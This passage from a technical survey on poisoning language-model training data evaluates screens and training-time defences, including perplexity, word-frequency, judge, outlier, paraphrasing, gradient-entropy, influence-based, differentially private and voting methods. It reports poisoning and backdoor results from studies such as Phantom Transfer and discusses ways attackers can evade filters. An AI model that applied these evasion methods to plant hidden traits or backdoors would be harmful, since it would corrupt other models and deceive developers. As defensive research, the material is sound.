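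Homeopathic learning complicates the attack because a poisoned example's effect can depend on the clean data trained alongside it. In the regression model, giving one poisoned example slightly more weight raises $\beta$ by an amount proportional to $\beta^2$. That increase is about 570 times larger with 100,000 clean lists in the training run than with none. The reward in Dataset Policy Gradient is also a derivative with respect to an example's weight, so an attacker who left the victim's clean data out of the simulation might see almost no reward for the texts that would work best once the victim mixed them in.

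## Screening the data before training

Most screens score each training example and discard those beyond a threshold. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that a screen discards, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples it discards. Paraphrasing instead keeps every example but rewrites it. No published study has run these screens on data from Dataset Policy Gradient, so the measurements here come from other kinds of poison.

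### Perplexity and language filters

A perplexity filter tests how well a language model predicts each text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

The developer sets the threshold using text known to be clean. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for Hindi language models, sets it at the 95th percentile, so the filter flags about 5% of clean text. The method assumes that poisoning makes text unnatural. This is true of attacks that insert a strange word into an ordinary sentence, but a long text can hide the word. Suppose a model gives every token in a normal text a probability of 10%, so the perplexity is 10. Replacing one token with another that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to about 18 in a 20-token sentence, but only to 10.6 in a 200-token passage.

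The assumption fails when the poisoned examples are fluent. Chaudhari and colleagues compared 100 examples of tampered reasoning with 100 clean ones. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than discarding examples at random.

Poisoned text can even be easier to predict than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes backdoors hidden in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. The poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than clean ones on all three tasks tested. The paper also tests a filter that trains a model on the suspect data and flags responses on which the model's loss is still high. On two of the tasks, practically every poisoned response had a lower loss than every clean one, so the filter ranked the poison as the least suspicious part of the data. Reversing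 the ranking would have caught nearly all of it, but a developer would have to know in advance whether the poison has a higher or lower loss than clean data.

A language filter uses a classifier such as fastText to estimate each text's language and discards texts in unexpected languages. It can only catch poison that changes the language of the text.

### The Phantom Transfer data

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested ten screens on the same poison, with random removal as a control. To make the data, they had a teacher model with a hidden liking for one subject write short answers to ordinary instructions, then removed answers that visibly showed the liking. The subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They then fine-tuned student models on the data and asked each 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president,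 leader or country. The success rate is the share of answers that named the subject.

With Gemma-3-12B as the teacher, the success rate averaged 51% across the four subjects and four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B). The rate averaged about 0.3% when the students were trained on answers from the same teacher without the liking. Unlike the lists of numbers in the first experiments on subliminal learning, this poison worked on models from several developers. The researchers suggest that, during pre-training, models learn common associations between subtle wording and particular subjects.

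The size of the effect was hard to predict. The pro-Reagan data had a success rate of 96% on Qwen3-14B and 74% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% on Gemma-4-12B. The pro-Stalin data generated by GPT-4.1 as the teacher had almost no effect on any student, perhaps because GPT-4.1's safety training stopped it from adopting the role. The researchers also made datasets for 30 public figures. In the largest Gemma student, which has 27 billion weights, the success rate rose by at least 20 percentage points for eight of them and did not rise for seven. The results for the four main subjects therefore overstate how dependable the attack is.

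The attack can change more than a model's favourites. A Llama model trained on poisoned data said it was conscious in 56% of its answers to questions on the subject, compared with 16% after training on clean data.

### Word frequencies

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect data $S$ with a reference dataset $R$. If a word $w$ appears $c_S(w)$ times among the $N_S$ words of the suspect data, and $c_R(w)$ times among the $N_R$ words of the reference, its ratio is

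$$r(w) = \frac{c_S(w)/N_S}{\big(c_R(w)+1\big)/N_R}$$

The added 1 prevents division by zero. If both datasets have a million words, a word that appears 500 times in the suspect data and never in the reference has a ratio of 500, while a word that appears 1,200 times in the suspect data and 1,000 times in the reference has a ratio of about 1.2. The filter discards every example that contains a word above the threshold. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold using a separate clean collection, choosing the lowest value at which no more than 5% of its examples contained a flagged word.

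Filtering works if the attack depends on a few distinctive words. The filter caught every example of an older backdoor that inserts an unusual word, and every example in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler. It caught none of the examples in another dataset, which plants a behaviour through questions about Israeli dishes.

The filter was little use against the Phantom Transfer data. When its reference was a set of ordinary answers to the same instructions, it flagged 4.1–5.1% of the poisoned examples, compared with 3.6% of a clean dataset. An informed version used clean answers from the same teacher as its reference, so that the hidden liking was the only intended difference between the two sets, but it flagged only 4.3–5.4%. Many of the flagged examples contained computer code, and the filter was reacting to the formatting. A poison can evade the filter by making hundreds of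 words slightly more common without pushing any single word over the threshold.

### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the data and selects which examples to discard. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini as the judge in two versions of the screening. In the basic version, the judge read up to 1,000 examples, described anything suspicious, and then checked every example against that description. In the informed version, the researchers replaced the judge's description with their own, which named the subject and explained how the attack worked.

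The judge caught every example in three older poisoned datasets (backdoor, Hitler and Israeli dishes), with a false-alarm rate of 6% for the backdoor and close to zero for the other two. The team also rebuilt two older attacks that hide answers to quiz questions in a code, such as the choice of a flower's name. When given a description of each code, GPT-5 caught all 1,035 poisoned examples of each attack and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones.

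On the Phantom Transfer data, the basic judge flagged 0.1–1.2% of the examples, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. The flagged examples included requests for random passwords and for digits from a credit card number, which look suspicious but have nothing to do with the attack. The informed judge flagged 1.4–5.8%. In the pro-UK data, it flagged an answer that gave tea as an example of a liquid, and in the pro-Reagan data, one that completed a sentence about a holiday with "California". These are sensible guesses, but most of the answers contain no such hint.

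The detection rate is low partly because the researchers had already used the same model to remove the most revealing answers when they prepared the data. A different or stronger judge might find more. But an attacker can run a publicly available judge before publishing a dataset, so a developer who relies on that judge could also be screening data already filtered with it.

Looking for overt opinions may also be the wrong way to screen data. The researchers made another, unfiltered set of answers by adding a steering vector to the teacher's activations. Many of these answers openly praised the subject, yet they had less effect on the students. Even when the researchers also counted mentions of closely related subjects, the success rate was below 20% in most settings and never exceeded 26%. They call this result confusing, but it suggests that how openly a text expresses a view is a poor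 guide to how strongly training on it will instil that view.

### What a 5% detection rate achieves

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 examples in a dataset are poisoned, and that a filter has a detection rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It removes 5 poisoned examples and 495 clean ones, leaving 95 poisoned examples among 9,500. The poisoned fraction is still 1%, although the developer has discarded 5% of the data.

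In general, if the poisoned fraction is $\pi$, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the poisoned fraction after filtering is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

When $d$ equals $f$, the formula reduces to $\pi$. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to better filters on the same dataset.

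| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Poisoned examples left | Poisoned fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 495 | 95 | 1.00% |
| 50% | 5% | 50 | 495 | 50 | 0.53% |
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 0.11% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 0.10% |

Even the filter in the third row removes more than five clean examples for every poisoned one, so anyone checking the discarded examples by hand would see mostly clean ones.

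Ten remaining examples may also be enough. Sun and colleagues used only ten in their attack on poems, although a larger clean set might have weakened it. When the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, an attacker can compensate for a good filter by adding more. *AI Integrity* (2026) estimates how much poison this would take for a backdoor planted in pre-training, based on Souly and colleagues' finding that the attack needs a near-constant number of documents. Against a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

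### Outliers among embeddings

Other screens look for examples that differ from the rest of the dataset. An embedding model converts each example into a list of numbers, $h_i$, so that similar texts have similar lists. Activation clustering sorts these lists into two groups and treats an unusually small or distinct group as suspicious. The spectral signatures method finds the direction $v$ in which the lists vary most and scores each example by its distance from the mean $\mu$ along that direction:

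$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big)^2$$

It then discards the examples with the highest scores. SPECTRE refines this method by estimating the mean and spread of the clean data in a way that a few outliers can't distort much, then rescaling the data before looking for unusual directions. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the examples that end up alone after only a few splits.

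All four assume that most of the data is clean. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 0 for every clean example and 10 for every poisoned one, and an example's score is its squared distance from the mean. If 5% of the data is poisoned, the mean is 0.5, so a poisoned example scores 90.25 and a clean one scores 0.25. If 60% is poisoned, the mean is 6, so a poisoned example scores 16 and a clean one scores 36, and the filter discards clean data first. If everything is poisoned, every example scores zero.

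Draganov and colleagues applied these methods to the Phantom Transfer data and then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining data. They also tried a classifier based on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, which they trained on labelled examples of all four poisons.

| Screen | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 63% |
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
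| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

Each figure for a single subject comes from one training run and 50 questions, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. Removing a random tenth of the pro-UK data lowered the success rate by ten points. Of the four outlier methods, only activation clustering gave a lower success rate than random removal for every subject, and the difference was just 6–14 points.

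The poison leaves statistical traces in individual examples. The classifier labelled each example as clean or as favouring one of the four subjects, and it was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the pro-Stalin data best, and filtering removed the pro-Stalin effect completely. Some of the success of filtering on the other subjects may come from shrinking the datasets, since only 4,266 examples were left in the pro-UK set. A real developer would rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the exact poison they were trying to find.

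A developer could also test the dataset as a whole. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study that looks for subliminal signals in a dataset's average representation. Averaging helps because random variation cancels out. If poisoning shifts some feature of each example by only a twentieth of its standard deviation, no single example looks unusual, but the average of 10,000 examples moves by five standard errors. The developer would need a trustworthy clean dataset of the same kind for comparison. Even then, a difference would not prove poisoning, because an innocent change of style could also cause it.

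### Paraphrasing every response

A developer can paraphrase the data without knowing which examples are poisoned. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer before training. The table shows success rates averaged over the four students.

| Screen | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 82% | 25% | 34% | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 63% | 82% | 36% | 42% | 56% |
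| Word frequencies, basic | 66% | 80% | 23% | 37% | 52% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 61% | 81% | 36% | 34% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 72% | 73% | 33% | 36% | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 55% | 72% | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 41% | 50% | 16% | 37% | 36% |

The filters made no clear difference. Random removal cannot plausibly strengthen an attack, so its higher average roughly shows how much the results vary by chance. Paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack for three subjects but had no measurable effect on the pro-UK data. The 36% average is still far above the 0.3% for clean data.

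The effect of paraphrasing should depend on which part of the text carries the poison. Let $g(x)$ be the training gradient of a text $x$. One can split it into two parts:

$$g(x) = m(x) + e(x), \qquad m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q(x)}\big[g(x')\big]$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the range of paraphrases that the rewriting model might produce, so $m(x)$ is what those paraphrases have in common on average, and $e(x)$ is what depends on the original's exact tokens. Training on a random paraphrase keeps $m(x)$ and replaces $e(x)$ with a new remainder that averages zero. Over many examples, these remainders mostly cancel out. If 90% of an attack's push on the target metric came from exact tokens, paraphrasing would leave about a tenth of it. If 20% did, it would leave about 80%. (This treats training as one small step, so it is only a rough guide to success rates.)

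In the pro-UK data, the paraphraser changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags" in a list of things that people forget to buy for a party, which removed a British expression. But paraphrasing should not change tea to another drink, because that would alter the answer's meaning. Many of the answers are also only a few words long, which leaves little to reword.

The calculation assumes that the paraphraser has no hidden tendency. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested what happens if it does. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things, such as microscopes. A judge discarded any unfaithful paraphrases. They then trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

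The model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points and its preference for eagles by 11, compared with a model trained on neutral paraphrases. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2–3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. When the original sentences criticised dolphins or eagles, the preferences still rose by 18 and 13 points. Blank and colleagues also passed on a preference for tigers through paraphrases, using Llama-3.1-8B.

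So exact wording can pass on a preference even when the meaning is fixed, at least between copies of the same model. This supports paraphrasing as a defence against poison that depends on exact wording, but the developer must be able to trust the paraphraser. A paraphraser from a different family than the model being trained seems safer, because signals in exact wording have mostly failed to transfer between families.

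### How far the Phantom Transfer results reach

The main Phantom Transfer datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the four outlier methods had no clean majority to compare the poison with. Their failure is therefore little evidence of how they would perform on a small poison set in a large clean dataset. Draganov and colleagues also used embeddings from a general-purpose model. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE were designed for the activations of a model trained on the poisoned data, and those activations may contain more information about the attack.

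Screening can still fail when most of the data is clean. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The poison was meant to make a model reveal private training data. Three anomaly detectors, each set to flag 2% of the examples, screened the prompts, the responses and both together. A judge also rated each example's relevance and safety. Most of these attempts caught none of the poison.

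The lack of clean data matters less for the other screens. A judge can assess an example by itself, a word-frequency filter has its own reference dataset, and paraphrasing treats every example the same way. But the lack of clean data probably made the attack stronger than a realistic one. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the fraction that was poisoned. Pro-Catholic data with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as data with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is also 40%. Adding trusted clean data may therefore be a better defence against a constant bias than any of the filters, if the developer has enough of it. But clean data can help a backdoor attack, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, where clean lists of numbers made the poison work.

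Draganov and colleagues made one mixed dataset, in which half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. Models trained on it showed the preference mainly when a question mentioned a second subject. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this version of the attack. They did not test a poisoned fraction close to the 1% that is common in work on other attacks.

The poison also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% after training on the four poisoned datasets from the Gemma teacher, compared with 56% after training on the clean version. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the gap was smaller, at 56–63% compared with 70%. A developer with a comparable clean dataset could have seen from this drop that something was wrong, without knowing about the hidden preference.

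The researchers who ran the study thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not show them to independent readers. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers were only slightly better than chance at predicting the side effects of small datasets, so people might not do much better than the filters. However, that experiment used different data, and the readers had to predict an effect, not just decide whether a dataset was suspicious.

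### Screening text from Dataset Policy Gradient

Thrush and colleagues published samples of four kinds of text from their generators: gibberish, stories in Spanish, a verbatim identifier, and nearly normal biographies. The verdicts in the table are inferences from those samples and from how each screen works, and nobody has tested them.

| Text | Perplexity | Language filter | Word frequencies | Judge | Paraphrasing |
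|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Catches it | Probably catches much of it | Catches it | Catches it | Removes most of the effect |
| Spanish stories | Depends on the scoring model | Catches them | Catches them | Catches them | Keeps the effect if the paraphrases are in Spanish |
| Verbatim identifier | May miss it | Probably misses it | Catches it | Catches it | May copy it |
| Nearly normal prose | Mostly misses it | Misses it | Unclear | Mostly misses it | Probably removes the effect |

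The gibberish is the easiest to detect, because a language model would assign very low probability to its strings of unrelated words. A model trained mainly on English would also assign low probability to the Spanish stories, but a multilingual model might not. Outlier methods should also detect both kinds of text if they make up a small part of an otherwise clean English dataset. If they make up all of it, those methods have no normal text to compare them with, but a developer could see the problem by reading a few examples.

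The identifier might slip past a perplexity filter because the fluent text after it lowers the average perplexity. A word-frequency filter should catch it, since it is one long "word" that recurs throughout the data but never appears in a reference dataset. Paraphrasing is the riskiest screen to rely on. A faithful paraphraser tends to copy names and codes exactly, so it could leave the identifier in the cleaned data.

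The biographies used to encode a QR code or the number 67 in GPT-2's weights are the hardest to screen. A filter would remove some of them, such as the one with a fragment of program code in the middle of a sentence, but these look like ordinary mistakes by a small generator. A judge would have less evidence than in the Phantom Transfer tests, where the data contained faint hints of a subject, because a sentence about a rally driver contains no hint of a pattern in 42 weights.

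It is harder to predict whether word frequencies would reveal the poisoning. Training changed how the generator writes, and nothing in the reward kept its output close to the original, so some words may have become much more common. The fairest check would compare the text with paraphrases from the generator before this training, but a developer who had only downloaded the dataset would not have those. A comparison with general web text would mostly detect the normal style of a language model.

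Paraphrasing is the most promising screen for this kind of text. The signs of a few particular weights are unrelated to a biography's meaning, so the effect must depend on small details of wording that a different model would not reproduce. A simple test would be to paraphrase the finished dataset with another model, train GPT-2 on the paraphrased version, and see whether the code still scans. This test would provide weaker evidence about a planted behaviour, which could depend partly on wording and partly on meaning.

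Data with a real effect on a model can also pass the simpler filters. The text from the SGD-trained generators made a model better at predicting Spanish stories but was not in Spanish, so a language filter would have let it through. A search for the most obvious words would have missed the preference for academic careers that Ye and colleagues planted. A judge might struggle with such data because it would not have the list of eight possible behaviours that the language models in their prediction test chose from.

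An attacker can also run most of these screens before publishing anything, or add a known filter's score to the generator's reward, though the added score would probably weaken the planted effect somewhat. The attacker would find it harder to prepare for a screen that the developer keeps private or a paraphraser whose output is unpredictable.

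## Defences that act during training

The screens described so far check each example's text or embedding. A developer who has the model's weights can also compute how each example would change the model, using the same gradients an attacker uses to make poison. Other defences leave the poison in the data but limit how much a few examples can affect the model.

### The shape of an example's gradient

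The gradient for a layer of weights is a matrix of the same shape as the layer. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) filter fine-tuning data by how evenly these strengths are spread. They expect a clean example's gradient to be concentrated in a few patterns and a backdoor example's gradient to spread over more, because a backdoor example has to teach both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the planted response.

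The filter works as follows:

1. Take one example and compute the gradient of its loss for the model's last layer, the output layer.
2. Keep only the first eighth of the rows and columns, to save time.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum, which gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$.
4. Compute the normalised entropy of the shares, which runs from 0 (one pattern dominates) to 1 (all are equally strong):

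$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

5. After scoring every example, set the threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.
6. Discard the examples above the threshold.

With four patterns instead of 16, shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.51, and shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92.

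Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the data poisoned. They used four kinds of trigger: rare strings of letters, a fixed sentence, several words placed in different parts of the prompt, and a Biblical writing style. The table gives the range across these triggers for each of four question-answering datasets. The last column comes from a separate test on unpoisoned data, and the column before it is calculated from the published accuracy scores.

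| Dataset | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered | Poisoned examples caught | Clean share of discarded examples | Clean data kept when nothing is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 50–99% | 0% | 100% | 42–46% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 94–99.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 95–99% | 0% | 100% | 0.6–0.8% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 96–99% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 99.4% |

The filter performed very well and wrongly removed only about 9% of the clean examples in WebQA. It also caught all the poison when poison made up 90% of the data. Clustering methods did badly in that test, for the same reason that embedding outliers are hard to find when most of the data is poisoned. Scoring takes 20–50 milliseconds per example, so 100,000 examples would take about 33 to 83 minutes.

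However, all four attacks planted the same response, an ordinary answer followed by an invitation to click on a malicious link. The gradient for the output layer is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top$$

where $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution for token $t$, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the internal state. Each token therefore adds one pattern. Answers in question-answering datasets are usually short, so an extra sentence about a link could raise the entropy simply by adding surprising tokens. The filter may do worse on poison whose responses are as long and as ordinary as the clean ones.

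Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own filter by adding ordinary sentences to the prompt and more of the correct answer to the response. The filter still caught all the poison, which they attribute partly to the link dominating the gradient. They did not try optimising the poison directly for low entropy. They expect this to be hard because text is discrete and the attacker would have to differentiate through the decomposition. Reinforcement learning can work with discrete text and a non-differentiable score, so these obstacles may matter less to an attacker who uses it to train a generator.

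They did not test the filter on optimised text either. The texts Bouaziz and colleagues made by gradient matching would be a natural first test, because each one imitates the gradient of a secret prompt and response. The biographies from Dataset Policy Gradient would probably be harder to catch. The filter examines the corner of the output layer where Thrush and colleagues wrote their pictures, but that corner has about 600,000 weights in GPT-2, and the picture of the number 67 used 42 of them. A consistent push on so few weights would hardly change the entropy.

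### Influence on a check set

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) look for poisoned examples with influence functions, a tool attackers also use to choose which examples to edit. They studied models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed the sentiment of the document, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a demographic bias, and the attacks needed no trigger.

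The defender first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then estimates how much each training example affects the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents, using a fast approximation to the inverse Hessian. The defender then checks the 20% of examples with the largest effects, in either direction, using a sentiment classifier, a safety classifier, a test of factual consistency and a measure of how differently the summary describes demographic groups. An example that fails any of these checks counts as poisoned.

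With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained 71–86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the complete method had a detection rate of 84–94%, and that 86–96% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The detection rate cannot refer to all the poisoned examples, because the second check only examines the top 20%. If it refers to those that reached the second check, the method caught roughly 60–80% of all the poisoned examples. The cut-off also limits detection when much of the data is poisoned. If half the data is poisoned, the top 20% can contain at most two fifths of the poisoned examples.

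When the attacker spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence, the reported detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. This was a fairly mild test because the attacker only chose among existing kinds of poison. Thota and Nilizadeh did not test text optimised with gradients.

### The attacker knows the target

The second check worked because each test was built for one of the planted behaviours. A real defender usually doesn't know the behaviour, and this is the main advantage an attacker has in using gradients. After one small SGD step, the attacker's score for an example and the defender's score are

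$$r_i = -\eta\, \nabla\Phi \cdot \nabla \ell_i \qquad\qquad v_i = -\eta\, \nabla V \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

where $V$ is the loss on the defender's check set. An example can have a large $r_i$ and a $v_i$ of zero. In the earlier example with two weights, the target metric was the weight $a$, and the rephrasing with the highest reward changed only $a$. A check set whose loss depended only on $b$ would have given that rephrasing no influence at all. Large models leave plenty of room for this, because two unrelated directions among 124 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0001.

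A defender could write a metric for each behaviour of concern and compute metagradients for all of them. The metrics would share one training run, so each extra behaviour would need only another backward calculation. This might work for a short list of serious behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests. It would be less useful against a preference for one brand, because the defender would have to guess the brand. No published experiment has tested this defence on data from Dataset Policy Gradient.

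Egan and colleagues found a way to recover a hidden trait without guessing it, at least in subliminal learning. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same suspect model. The defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each one and records the changes in weights, $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$. The estimated trait direction is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

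where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets. The idea is that different tasks need different skills, while a teacher with a hidden trait passes it on to roughly the same extent every time.

Suppose three datasets move the model by 10, 2 and 6 units towards some skill, and by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 units towards the trait. The average change points mostly towards the skill. When the two movements are uncorrelated, as here, applying $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. The skill gets 6 ÷ 10.7, or about 0.56, and the trait gets 1 ÷ 0.005, or 200, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait. The defender then exaggerates this direction in the model and reads its outputs. In tests with animal preferences on Qwen2.5-7B, the exaggerated models mentioned the animal in reply to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed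 the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The method always returns a direction, which may be harmless. It also fails if the trait passes unevenly between datasets, or if the tasks themselves require the trait. Egan and colleagues consider an uneven trait less dangerous because the student would not show it reliably, but an attacker who deliberately poisons the data may need the behaviour in only one setting. A developer with one dataset from an unknown generator could split it by topic, but the generator's normal writing style would also be consistent across the parts. Egan and colleagues tested the method on traits passed on by a prompted teacher, and it has not been tried on optimised text.

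### Whether optimised examples stand out

Optimised examples can share a goal without having noticeably similar gradients, because each example may contribute very little. Suppose each example's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the direction the attacker needs, and the remaining parts of the gradients are unrelated to one another. The gradients of any two examples then have a cosine of about 0.0025 with each other, which is too small to notice. Yet the average gradient of 1,000 such examples has a cosine of about 0.85 with the attacker's direction, because the unrelated parts mostly cancel.

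This suggests averaging the gradients from each data source and comparing the result with the average for trusted data of the same kind. The method would work much less well on a finished mixture. If those 1,000 examples are mixed with 99,000 clean ones whose gradients vary just as randomly, the cosine drops to 0.16. Real gradients also share large components that reflect topic and style, and these could hide a small component shared by the poisoned examples.

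Adam helps the attacker in this respect, because its rewards depend most on weights with batch gradients near zero. These small entries add almost nothing to a singular value or to the length of a gradient. An attacker who uses few examples will find it harder to avoid detection, since each example must have a larger effect. Even then, part of the effect may come from how the examples combine, as with the sets that Muhamed and colleagues selected. A filter that scores examples one at a time would miss that part.

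### Differentially private training

Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single record in a dataset can change the result of a calculation very much. Its original purpose was to protect the people in the dataset, but it also limits what a poisoner can do. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of models $\mathcal{S}$,

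$$P\big(M(D') \in \mathcal{S}\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D) \in \mathcal{S}\big) + \delta$$

According to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), the most prominent way to achieve this in machine learning is DP-SGD. It shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit $C$, then adds random noise $z_t$ to the batch:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\big(1, C/\lVert g_i \rVert\big) + \sigma C z_t\Big)$$

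The limit, the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps together determine $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

The guarantee covers one example, so with $k$ poisoned examples it must be applied $k$ times, and the factor grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$ (taking $\delta$ as zero). Suppose 0.1% of training runs on clean data would produce a model with the unwanted behaviour. The table shows how far poisoning could raise that figure.

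| Poisoned examples | Factor, ε = 1 | Highest probability | Factor, ε = 0.1 | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No limit | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | No limit | 148 | 15% |
| 250 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | No limit | 7 × 10¹⁰ | No limit |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee gives no meaningful protection against the ten examples that Sun and colleagues used to plant content in poems. Keeping the factor below 10 against 250 poisoned examples would require $\varepsilon$ below about 0.009. The noise needed for that would probably prevent the model from learning much of what the developer wants to teach it.

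The bound describes the worst case, and real attacks may do much less damage. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a version of the bound for poisoning, then used gradient descent to optimise poison against simple private models trained on numerical data. Their attacks worked once they could change enough of the data, but did less damage than the bound allows. They also showed that the guarantee is weaker when $\delta$ is above zero, as it is for DP-SGD. An attacker who changes enough examples might then reach the goal completely, which is impossible when $\delta$ is zero.

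The noise could still disrupt a faint pattern in the weights. With a batch of 1,024 examples and $\sigma$ and $C$ both equal to 1, the noise on each weight is about 0.001 per step. If the poison adds a steady 0.00001 to some weight at each step, then after 96 steps it has added about 0.001, while the accumulated noise is about 0.01. The weight would move in the attacker's direction only about 54% of the time, which is not enough to draw a QR code. A behaviour that depends on many weights at once would survive the noise better. No one has tested either case with optimised text.

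### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also split the data into separate parts, called shards, train one model on each, and let the models vote. A poisoned example can then affect only one vote. If the leading answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, no set of $k$ poisoned examples can change the result as long as

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

Each changed vote can move from the leader to the runner-up and narrow the gap by two, which is why $k$ counts twice. Suppose 13 of 20 models vote for the leading answer, 5 for the runner-up and 2 for a third answer. The gap is 8, so the result is certified against three poisoned examples. Three changed votes would make it 10 to 8, but a fourth would produce a tie.

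This defence suits classification, where the models choose from a short list of labels. If 18 out of 20 models call a review positive and 2 call it negative, seven poisoned examples cannot change the result. If the same models write a reply to the review, they may produce 20 different sentences, so no sentence will lead the vote by a useful margin.

Voting on one token at a time avoids splitting the vote but creates another problem. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that the certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine are fixed. If poison changes the second token, the models continue from a different text and the later certificates no longer apply. A passage is therefore only as safe as its least certain token. Many changes are also harmless, such as a different opening word in otherwise correct advice.

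Ghitu and Wicker therefore also certify that poison cannot produce a particular harmful output. In the vote above, suppose an attacker wants the third answer, which has 2 votes, to beat the leader, which has 13. Five poisoned examples would still leave the leader ahead by 8 votes to 7, so the attacker needs six. Protection against one specific answer is thus stronger than protection against any change.

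Their best result comes from a task close to classification, in which a model picks one of 150 software tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on each. For the median test prompt, the attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different tool. The models picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

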